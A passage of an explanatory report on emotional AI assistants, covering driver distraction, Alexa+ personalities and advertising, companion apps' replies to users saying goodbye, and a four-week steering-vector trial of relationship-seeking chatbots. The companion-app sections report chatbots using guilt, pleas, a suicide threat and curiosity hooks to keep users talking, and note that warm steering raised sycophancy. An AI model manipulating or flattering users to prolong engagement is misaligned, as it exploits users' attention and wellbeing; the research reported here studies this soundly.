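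Speaking seems to demand more of drivers than listening does. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* describes laboratory experiments in which talking delayed the rapid eye movements people use to find and fix on things, while listening did not. Even a kind-sounding assistant could therefore do harm if it prompts a driver to describe a bad day while crossing a busy junction.

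The same coaxing may help on an empty road at night. ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) reports on an experiment in which British and Chinese researchers simulated late-night drives. Drivers who answered the assistant's questions or repeated its phrases felt less sleepy and kept more steadily to their lane. Repeating phrases worked about as well as anything else, and it requires no simulated sympathy. Speaking may also explain part of the 2005 result, since the matched drivers spoke more and felt more alert.

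### Matching the mood or changing it

Researchers also disagree about what an emotional voice should do. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (Braun, 2020), a review of research on emotion at the wheel, supports the view that drivers are safest when moderately alert and in a slightly positive mood. On that view, a car should try to improve an upset driver's mood, whereas the 2005 experiment favours a voice as subdued as the driver. The two could be compatible if the voice started subdued and gradually brightened. Jonsson and colleagues did not test this, as Chris kept the same tone for the whole drive.

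They conflict more sharply over happy drivers. Braun's review covers a few studies in which intense happiness made driving worse, and an energetic voice might strengthen that effect in an excited driver.

Braun's review links anger to dangerous driving more firmly than any other emotion, through slower reactions and poorer judgement of risk. Jonsson and colleagues mention road rage as a reason for their research, but to measure how upset people were, they used a questionnaire that covered sadness, fear, guilt and revulsion, and not anger. Their result therefore doesn't support answering an angry driver in an angry voice.

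Liu, Mengke and colleagues (2026) describe a newer design in *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems*. Their system estimates the driver's emotion from speech and the hazards from images of the road. It gives a safety reminder first, then offers support suited to the emotion. They scored it on a dataset that pairs emotional speech with descriptions of roads. This tests whether the system recognises anger and produces a suitable reply, but testing whether the reply makes an angry person drive more safely would require a simulator.

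## Alexa, from two programmed tones to a choice of personalities

In November 2019, Amazon gave outside developers a way to make Alexa sound happy or disappointed. Alexa's usual monotone had annoyed some of the people who build skills, as Amazon calls Alexa's apps, according to Bloomberg's *Alexa, are you disappointed in me?*

### Two tones at three intensities

In *Use New Alexa Emotions and Speaking Styles*, Gao (2019) explained how developers can give Alexa an emotional tone. They mark a line of text as "excited" or "disappointed" and set the intensity to low, medium or high. Amazon's speech software reads the line in that tone.

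The developer therefore chooses the emotion in advance. A quiz skill checks whether each answer is right, so its developer can have Alexa give congratulations in an excited voice without knowing the player's mood. A player who guessed at random and doesn't care about the result hears the same excited voice as one who badly wanted to win.

Amazon described the second tone as "disappointed/empathetic". Disappointment would be Alexa's own feeling and empathy would be a response to the user's, but the two sound the same, so listeners have to work out from context which is meant. Gao suggests using the tone to tell fans that their team has lost.

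Gao also reports that early customer feedback showed a 30% increase in overall satisfaction with the voice experience when Alexa responded with emotions. This figure measures how much people liked listening to Alexa, not whether they used it more often, bought more or felt better afterwards. Gao doesn't say how many customers gave feedback, what Amazon asked them or what the 30% is a percentage of. It could mean, for example, that the average rating rose from 3 to 3.9 out of 5, or that the share of satisfied customers rose from 50% to 65%.

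Gao does specify blind listening tests for two other voices in the same announcement. Listeners rated a newsreader style 31% more natural than the standard voice and a music style 84% more natural. Amazon recommended the emotional tones mainly for games and sport, where people expect some excitement.

### The same forecast in two styles

Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses large language models to compose its answers, so developers don't have to mark each line. Amazon's help page *About Alexa's Personality with Alexa+* describes the standard character as "upbeat and curious". Users can also choose among four other styles. *Alexa*, an index of reports on the French technology site Begeek, dates the first three to late February 2026 and the fourth to mid-March.

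Amazon calls the styles Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Brief leaves out small talk, Chill is relaxed, and Sweet is "your biggest cheerleader". Sassy is sarcastic and sometimes uses censored swear words. Users must pass extra security checks to turn on Sassy, and it doesn't work in children's mode.

Tech Edition's *Amazon adds personality options to Alexa+ for customised conversations* quotes two replies to the question "Alexa, how's it going?" The Chill personality answered that "all systems are Zen", and the Sweet personality said, "I'm radiating pure joy". The Sweet reply clearly simulates emotion, and the user chose that personality from a menu.

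Amazon builds each style from five dimensions. It describes the styles only in words and doesn't say where each one falls on every dimension, so "probably" in this table marks an inference from those descriptions.

| Dimension | Range | Brief | Sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Concise to verbose | Concise | Probably wordier |
| Emotional openness | Reserved to enthusiastic | Probably reserved | Enthusiastic |
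| Formality | Professional to casual | Casual | Casual |
| Directness | Diplomatic to blunt | Direct | Probably more diplomatic |
| Humour | Subtle wit to overt sarcasm | Very little | Probably gentle |

Suppose a user asks Alexa about the weather. In the Brief style, it might say, "12 degrees, rain from three." In the Sweet style, it might say, "You've got a lovely dry morning ahead! It's 12 degrees, and the rain holds off until three, so take your umbrella and enjoy every minute!" These invented answers give the same forecast, but the second is five times as long and takes about ten seconds to say at an ordinary pace, instead of two.

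Only emotional openness is directly about showing feelings. The Sweet answer also differs in length and directness, so someone who prefers it may like the enthusiasm or just a fuller answer.

Amazon says it created Brief because customers had asked for shorter, more direct responses. This counts against the idea that everyone wants a warm assistant, and it comes from a company with good reason to promote warmth. Android Authority, a technology site, recommends Brief to anyone who has asked a simple question and felt that Alexa was "warming up for a monologue". But people who want fewer words may not want less warmth, since a short answer can sound friendly. Figures on how many people choose each style would help show what users prefer, although many never change a default setting.

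### How Alexa+ earns money

Amazon includes Alexa+ in Prime, its membership scheme for fast delivery, video and other services, and charges other customers $19.99 a month (Amazon, 2025, updated July 2026). That is about $240 a year, compared with $139 for Prime in the United States, so the separate price mostly gives customers a reason to join Prime. Alexa+ was still free for members in October 2026, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026).

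Alexa+ also has a limited free version in the Alexa app and on the web, but it doesn't work on Echo speakers or Fire TV devices, according to Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+*. A household that wants Alexa+ on those devices has to pay.

Purchases are a second source of income. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, dated May 2026, states that buying through Alexa is on by default and uses the user's normal payment and delivery settings. Users can require a spoken code or turn voice purchasing off.

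The third source is advertising. In 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that longer conversations with Alexa+ would create opportunities for advertising, which could help people discover products and serve as "a lever to drive revenue", according to eMarketer's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+*. Until then, Alexa's only ads had been recorded spots between songs and occasional banners on screens, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy to Bring AI-Driven Ads into Alexa+ Conversational Shopping*. Jassy also raised the possibility of an ad-free subscription, but Amazon's July 2026 description of Alexa+ doesn't mention one.

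Amazon has since put advertising into several kinds of conversation on the Echo Show, its speaker with a screen:

- In August 2025, it began mixing sponsored products into the answers when customers ask for product recommendations (Amazon's *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025)).
- In October 2025, it added sponsored tiles to the results when someone asks for, say, comedy films (Amazon's *Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI* (2025)). In April 2026, it opened this format to more advertisers, as Amazon's *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available* (2026) explains.
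- In June 2026, it introduced ads that take a customer all the way to a purchase inside the conversation. The first advertisers were the pizza chain Papa Johns and three musicians selling concert tickets.

The June announcement, Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), describes a case similar to the driver's coffee stop. A hungry customer asks for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an ad for Papa Johns. Using the customer's favourite toppings from past conversations, Alexa asks whether to order a large pepperoni "for a relaxing night in". The suggestion is convenient and friendly, but an advertiser is paying for it. A device with a screen can show a "sponsored" label next to the pizza, while on a speaker without one, Alexa would have to say aloud that the suggestion is sponsored.

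Advertising also gives Amazon a reason to prolong conversations. PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race* describes how shoppers narrow down what they want over several questions and answers, each a chance to show a sponsored product. Nearly 20% of shoppers who responded to a brand's prompt in Rufus, then Amazon's shopping assistant, went on talking about that brand.

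*Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers spent $19.64 billion with Amazon in the third quarter of 2026, though this covers the whole company and not just Alexa. Carmakers hope to sell services through their own assistants in a similar way. Alexa+ already runs in some cars, including BMWs, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

Amazon may earn more from an assistant that people find quick and use often than from one that keeps them talking. A warm personality could serve this business by making people willing to chat longer, but shopping for a tent takes several questions whatever the assistant's tone, and the Brief personality shortens conversations.

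### Twice as much talking and three times the purchases

In March 2026, Moz Thomas, an Amazon director responsible for Prime benefits, said in an interview in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that customers were talking to Alexa+ twice as much as to the old version and completing three times as many purchases on devices. Jassy repeated both figures on the first-quarter earnings call and added that customers streamed 25% more music and used smart-home functions 50% more.

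On the next call, Jassy said that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates (Retail Dive, 2026). If 4 in 100 comparable shoppers joined without trying Alexa+, a 25% higher rate would mean 5 in 100.

None of these figures can be credited to personality. The four optional styles can explain very little of the first two figures, because Thomas gave the interview about three weeks after the earliest styles appeared. The standard Alexa+ character is older, but it arrived with many other changes.

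The biggest change is in what Alexa can do. The old version mostly handled single commands, while Alexa+ can build a shopping list, book a restaurant or watch for a price to fall. Thomas attributes the growth to Alexa+ being "able to actually do things for you". People also ask it for recipes five times as often, perhaps partly because it remembers who is vegetarian.

Alexa+ also makes it easier to keep talking. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people ask a second question without repeating the wake word, usually "Alexa". This could raise the number of requests even if nobody liked the new character. More talking can also be a bad sign, such as when a user has to explain the same request twice.

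Price affects the Prime figure in particular. Prime costs less than a separate Alexa+ subscription, so someone who tries the free version and wants Alexa+ on an Echo could join Prime to save money, even if they find the assistant's cheerfulness irritating. Shoppers who try a new Amazon product are probably also more interested in Amazon than those who don't, and more likely to join Prime with or without Alexa+.

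The mix of users has changed as well. Amazon offered early access first to owners of speakers with screens, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* (2025). People who own these speakers and try new software early may always have talked to Alexa more than average, and a screen makes it easier to choose a product. Suppose enthusiasts make ten requests a day and everyone else makes five. If only the enthusiasts upgrade, Alexa+ users will make twice as many requests as the rest even if the upgrade has no effect. Comparing the same people before and after the upgrade would avoid this problem, but it is unclear from the published statements whether Amazon did so.

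In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which requires neither Prime nor an Echo, as Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports. More than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025. In late July, Jassy said that more than 350 million shoppers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months. The product had had that name only since May, so the total almost certainly includes Rufus users. It had passed 400 million by the end of October, according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). Many of these people may only have typed a question on Amazon's website and never heard Alexa's voice.

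Jassy also said that American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 40% more per order than those who don't. Thomas told Modern Retail about using Alexa+ to choose an electric guitar as a birthday present. People are more likely to consult an assistant about a guitar than about washing-up liquid, so orders made with its help would be larger even if it persuaded nobody to spend more.

The purchase figure is also weak because Thomas and Jassy were speaking of purchases made on devices such as Echo speakers. If a family used to order batteries by phone and now orders them through the kitchen speaker, purchases on the device go up even though Amazon sells the same number of batteries. If very few people bought anything through the old Alexa, three times as many is still a small number.

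### How Amazon could test the personality

Like NIO, Amazon could find out what personality contributes by changing its assistant's manner but not its abilities. It could randomly assign styles to new Alexa+ households, keeping the price and Follow Up Mode the same for everyone. Random assignment would spread enthusiasts and sceptics evenly across the groups, so the mix of users would not skew the comparison.

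Comparing Brief with Sweet would not be enough, since they differ in length as well as warmth. Amazon would need four groups:

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Longer answers | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of warmth, and comparing the rows would show the effect of length. The longer neutral answers would need useful detail in place of the encouragement, such as the wind speed or tomorrow's forecast. Amazon would also have to assign whole households, because people in one home share their speakers.

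Users should remain free to switch styles, but Amazon should count them in their original group. Otherwise people who dislike warmth would leave the warm groups, and the remaining users would make warmth look more popular than it is. The number who switch would also be informative.

The test should last several months, so that the novelty can wear off, and it should count purchases across all of Amazon, minus returns. It should also record how often people start a conversation, whether Alexa completes the task, and whether they say they are glad to have the assistant.

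Amazon would need many households to detect a small effect. Suppose 5% of households buy something through Alexa in a given month, and a warm assistant raises that to 5.25%. Amazon would need about 120,000 households with a warm assistant, and as many with a neutral one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Thomas said in March that tens of millions of Prime members were already using Alexa+, so the test would involve only a small fraction of them.

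Such a test would measure the value of personality in the home, and drivers might respond differently.

### What Amazon tells users about personality and mood

Amazon is open about designing Alexa's personality. On its help page, it describes the character and invites users to ask for the weather "like a pirate". Users can also choose a style from a menu, including a sarcastic one, which makes it obvious that the personality is designed. In its FAQs, Amazon explains that Alexa+ adapts its tone so that it can "sound excited or empathetic" when the user's team wins or loses, without claiming that Alexa feels anything.

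Amazon is less careful in its marketing, where it calls Alexa "she", compares talking to Alexa+ to engaging with "an insightful friend" and says that the Sweet personality responds with "genuine warmth". In its Terms of Use, Amazon tells users that machine-learning models produce the responses and may get things wrong, but it doesn't mention simulated emotion. Amazon has some freedom in how it discloses this, and California's law on companion chatbots excludes certain voice-controlled speakers.

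Amazon says much less about whether Alexa estimates a user's mood from their voice, although it has been interested in the idea for a decade. *Amazon's Alexa Will Soon Be Able to Detect How You Feel* (Snyder, 2016) relayed a report that Alexa might one day recognise feelings from a person's tone. In 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had developed a way to detect frustration from tone and choice of words, for example after Alexa got a music request wrong.

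Amazon presented mood detection as part of Alexa+ at the product's launch in February 2025. *‘Alexa, what’s the new update?’* (Varley, 2025) quotes Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, as saying, "She understands I'm a little bit nervous, she's trying to calm me." In its coverage of the event, Engadget also reported that the model can detect tone and mood. Panay's remark may have been a fair description of the software or partly a joke, and a stage demonstration isn't enough to tell which.

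The FAQs also don't say whether Amazon estimates mood from voice recordings. They say that Amazon uses the recordings to respond to requests, personalise Alexa and improve its services. Amazon's example of Alexa sounding sympathetic after a defeat requires only the score and the name of the user's team. The Terms of Use explain that Amazon can build an acoustic model of a user's voice to recognise who is speaking, but they don't mention emotion or mood.

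In the same document, Amazon advises people who don't want it to use sensitive personal data for these purposes not to share such data with Alexa. Users can choose not to mention a medical diagnosis, but they can't withhold their tone of voice when they speak to Alexa.

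## Companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye

The most direct tests of whether an emotional message keeps people talking come from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, reports these tests and examines how apps reply when a user says goodbye. Emotional manipulation here means an emotional appeal an app makes after the goodbye to keep the user from leaving.

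About 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, say goodbye before closing the app, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), and on some apps more than half do so after a longer conversation. When a user says goodbye, the company knows they are about to leave, and its chatbot can still reply.

### Six replies to a goodbye

The researchers started fresh conversations on six apps. After the chatbot had replied four times, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The percentages give each tactic's share of the manipulative replies:

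- Premature exit (34%): the chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%): it implies that the user's departure will hurt it.
- Pressure to respond (20%): it asks questions that seem to demand an answer.
- Fear of missing out (16%): it hints at a reward for staying, such as a selfie it could show.
- Restraint (13%): it writes as if the user needed its permission to leave.
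- Ignoring the goodbye (3%): it carries on as if the user had not said it.

These add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

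Across the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, an average of 37.4%. The abstract of the paper's first version gave 43%, but the counts support the lower figure. The average without Chai is 43%, which may explain the earlier number. With Flourish included, the rate is 31%.

These rates are not a strict ranking of the apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and others might have behaved differently. The researchers reached Chai and Flourish, which had the two lowest rates, through software connections instead of the ordinary app.

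The definition of manipulation is also broad, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. But even excluding all such premature-exit replies, about a quarter of the goodbyes on the five apps got a manipulative answer.

The researchers wrote the goodbyes themselves, so the audit doesn't show how often real users get manipulative replies. If 11% to 20% of departures begin with a goodbye, and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, users would see one in roughly 4% to 7% of departures. Someone who uses an app once a day would see one or two a month.

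Other companion apps respond in a similar way when a user says they are leaving for good. In November 2025, *Playing Games with My Heart* tested five apps by telling each one that the user was going to unsubscribe and delete it. Replika and Linky asked why. Nomi begged the user to stay and said it would "miss you deeply". One message per app is too few to show how often this happens, but the test covered two apps, Linky and Nomi, that were not among the six in the Harvard audit.

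### An experiment with a chatbot called Jessie

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by paying adults from an online panel $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the style of a companion app. They analysed 1,161 participants. When the time was up, each participant chose one of three farewells to send, such as "I'm going to head off now". Jessie replied with one of six messages, assigned at random. The participant could then end the conversation by clicking a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

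| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | Jessie asks in surprise whether the user is really going and complains, "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
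| Premature exit | Jessie asks, "You're leaving already?" and adds that the two of them had only begun to get acquainted. | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although the Harvard Gazette reports that all six worked.

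The paper's headline claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" hook. The multiple is large because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no messages. Those who got the hook sent about three more messages and stayed about 82 seconds longer.

It also displays hardly any emotion. Jessie doesn't sound sad or hurt, and only mentions that there is something left to say. The reply with the most simulated emotion, in which Jessie claims to exist only for the user, added the least time and the fewest messages to conversations. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the wording of a reply can prolong a conversation, but much weaker evidence that simulated emotion does.

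The control message makes it hard to isolate the effect of emotion because it closes the conversation, whereas most of the others ask a question or leave something unsaid. A neutral question such as "Which film did you choose?" might have kept people just as long as a plea. Anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" after the hook had to send another message. People in that group wrote about five words per message, as in "Sure what is it?", compared with about ten in the others.

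In a further experiment, 1,160 adults chosen to represent the US population chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The chatbot's attempts to keep them talking worked equally well after either length of chat. Their success evidently doesn't depend on a bond with the chatbot, though a relationship of several months could make them more powerful.

All participants received the same offer of payment, so payment cannot explain the differences between the groups, but it may have affected how large those differences were. People who had set aside time for a paid task had little reason to hurry, and they said goodbye when instructed to rather than when they had planned to leave. Someone who has to catch a bus may ignore the same message.

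### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy talking further. The researchers tested whether each message increased a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also continued the conversation longer.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" hook. In the experiment with 5- and 15-minute chats, people who got the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got an ordinary goodbye. Both groups rated their expected enjoyment at about 57, so people stayed to find out what Jessie had to say without expecting to have more fun.

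Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after each of the five tactics, but none of the extra time, which fits people who send a quick retort and leave. Guilt explained none of the extra messages, words or time.

Participants gave these ratings from memory, after any further conversation, so a disappointing "one more thing" could have affected their answers. The researchers randomised only the messages, so the ratings may also reflect differences between people. Someone who is curious by nature may both give a high rating and chat for longer.

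The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In 75% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% objected, with some people counted in more than one group. Politeness was most common after the premature-exit and neglect messages, at about 55%. One participant reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough", while another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A third, replying to a message in which Jessie grabbed their arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening.

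This courtesy resembles the politeness towards a desktop computer that Nass reported in 1994. The questionnaire didn't ask about politeness, so how much it contributed is unknown. But such courtesy means that much of the extra engagement was people saying goodbye a second time.

Users may need to know a companion for longer than 15 minutes before they feel guilty about leaving it, as De Freitas and colleagues expected. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and several described feeling responsible for the companion. One woman had decided to delete Replika after finishing an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another wanted to break up with a character on Character.AI that had become possessive, and the character threatened to kill itself.

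These cases show that a plea can trouble someone who has known the character for months. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted online about their AI relationships, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI gives better evidence on effects over weeks.

People can feel responsible for much simpler machines too. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 whose on-screen creature died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults became attached to it although they knew it was not alive.

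### What a plea may cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using an app from an invented company called Companiona. Each read a goodbye and the chatbot's reply, which was either one of the same five manipulative messages or a flatter control, "Okay. That's all for now". They rated how manipulative the reply was and how they would react, on scales out of 100 where higher scores are worse for the company.

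| Tactic | Intention to quit | Bad word of mouth | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

Messages that used restraint or emotional neglect did worst on every measure. The "one more thing" hook, which had prolonged conversations most, had no statistically significant negative effect on any measure. The more manipulative people found a message, the worse they rated the company.

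De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when an app uses this hook. That is slightly too strong, because participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than the control, though they didn't hold it against the company. According to the summary of De Freitas's talk for HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a newer finding is that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they suspect a manipulative motive. Users who know the trick may therefore be more likely to leave.

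The participants were judging an app they had never used, and many people who say they would quit a service don't. The liability scores are especially hard to interpret, since even "Okay. That's all for now" scored 58. But some of the reaction was real, because a participant in the Jessie experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny".

Emotional displays can lose customers as well as keep them. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, the woman whose character had threatened suicide was afraid to try another AI relationship. But a man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid kept going back because its animated companions seemed so lifelike.

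Companion chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). In Oregon, a chatbot may not simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington's bill also covers simulated loneliness, guilt and abandonment when a user wants to cut back or delete the account (Washington State Legislature). Whether European law would forbid such messages depends on how courts read the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques.

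### If a company counts only minutes

A company that judged the five tactics only by how long they kept users talking would rank restraint second, although it made the most people want to quit. The extra minutes are also worth little compared with a regular user.

Suppose 1,000 people each chat for 30 minutes a day and say goodbye once. If every goodbye gets an "I need you" reply, and each reply extends the chat by the 26 seconds measured in the experiment, the app gains about 13 minutes per user per month, or 1.4%. If the pleas drive away 15 of the 1,000 users, total use is lower than it would have been without them. The average per remaining user still rises, so a manager who watches only that average will think the pleas are working.

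By the same calculation, the hook's 82 seconds would add about 41 minutes per user per month, and the experiment found no sign that it makes people want to quit. A company that weighed the added minutes against the users lost would therefore drop the pleading and keep the hook. De Freitas suggested to Harvard Gazette that apps which earn money from engagement should reconsider these tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them". Companies' fear of losing customers protects users much less from messages they hardly notice than from those they dislike. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may need to decide which of these less noticeable tactics are acceptable.

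It would help if the company counted a second goodbye as a failure rather than engagement. The company could also ask users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed.

None of this proves that companies designed the pleas. De Freitas and colleagues name three possible sources: training that rewards engagement, developers' instructions, and side effects of adapting a model. Some apps let users write characters, so another customer may have written the possessive lover. A user wrote the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure in a book.

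Training for longer conversations could produce emotional appeals without anyone asking for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest lasted over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such messages. But training that rewards whatever precedes a long conversation would reward these messages even if they don't cause the extra length.

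### What would carry over to a car or a speaker

Drivers rarely say goodbye to a car. The conversation ends when they arrive and get out. At home, it usually ends when the smart speaker has set the timer or read out the forecast. The assistant then has no farewell to answer, and a driver who has reached the office will not stay in the car for long to comfort it.

A closer parallel would be an owner who cancels a subscription, switches off the persona or trades in the car. The assistant could then look hurt, much as Nomi did when the evaluators said they would unsubscribe. An animated head like NOMI's might make this more effective than text on a screen, given how people cared for their Tamagotchis, but the experiments with Jessie used only text. Carmakers would also be taking a bigger risk than the makers of companion apps, because they gain little from an extra minute of conversation and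 an owner who finds the assistant clingy may buy the next car elsewhere.

The "one more thing" hook would transfer more easily because it needs neither a goodbye nor a relationship. After giving the weather, a smart speaker could say there is something else the user should know about Saturday, then wait to be asked. Amazon, which puts advertising into conversations with Alexa+, has more to gain from this than a carmaker does. In a moving car, the hook could also prolong a conversation that takes about as much of the driver's attention as a hands-free phone call.

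An assistant sometimes has a good reason to add something at the end of a conversation. "Your front left tyre is low" is useful to a driver about to set off, while "Before you go, there's something about your tyres" makes the driver ask for the same information. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of AI assistants in general, makes a similar distinction. Its instructions for judging conversations count withholding "information that could be given at once" as an engagement hook, and they also list guilt language such as "I was waiting for you". Carmakers and speaker makers could apply both checks to their own assistants' transcripts, including those in which the user never says goodbye.

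## A month-long trial of AI that seeks a relationship

The people who said goodbye to Jessie had known it for 15 minutes at most. A car or kitchen speaker keeps its character for years, so companies need to know whether users still enjoy a warm manner once they are used to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this by asking 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

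The trial varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how much it acted like a friend. A relationship-seeking chatbot simulates emotion, but also jokes, claims to have had life experiences, tells the user more and more about itself and signals that it cares.

### How the researchers set the dose

Companies usually make a chatbot warm by giving it written instructions. It is hard to make such instructions exactly twice as strong, and users can talk the chatbot out of them. Kirk and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model instead. Their model, Llama-3.1-70B, processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer, in this case the 31st:

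new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it gets one full copy of the vector and is at its friendliest, and at −1 it loses a full copy and becomes cold and formal. The trial also used +0.5 and −0.5. If a user mentions a terrible week, a model at −1 might list ways to reduce a workload, while a model at +1 might say that it hates to hear this and had a rough week too. (These replies are invented.)

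In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations with a model steered to different levels of friendliness. They found the model more relationship-seeking as the friendliness setting rose, in a roughly linear pattern, and its language stayed coherent. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered model hardly changed, while models whose manner was set by written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

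As a side effect, the vector made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial only used multipliers from −1 to +1, but people with a warm chatbot probably also had a more flattering one.

### What four weeks of conversation did

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five doses. They also randomised the conversation topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about British policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and participants earned £12 an hour. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

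The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking chatbots scored than the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
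| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

These figures compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones and leave out the ordinary model. A carmaker is more likely to choose between an ordinary assistant and a warm one, and that difference is probably smaller.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at the full dose. The researchers compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at +0.28. An assistant built on such a model therefore starts more than halfway to the peak, and giving it a gushing persona could easily push it past that point.

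The month also changed what people believed about AI. Those with a warm chatbot rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 5 points higher on whether AI really is conscious and has feelings, though most still thought it was not. A single session did not raise belief in real AI consciousness and feelings a month later, so it evidently takes repeated contact to persuade people that there may be real feelings behind the simulated ones.

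### Liking and wanting

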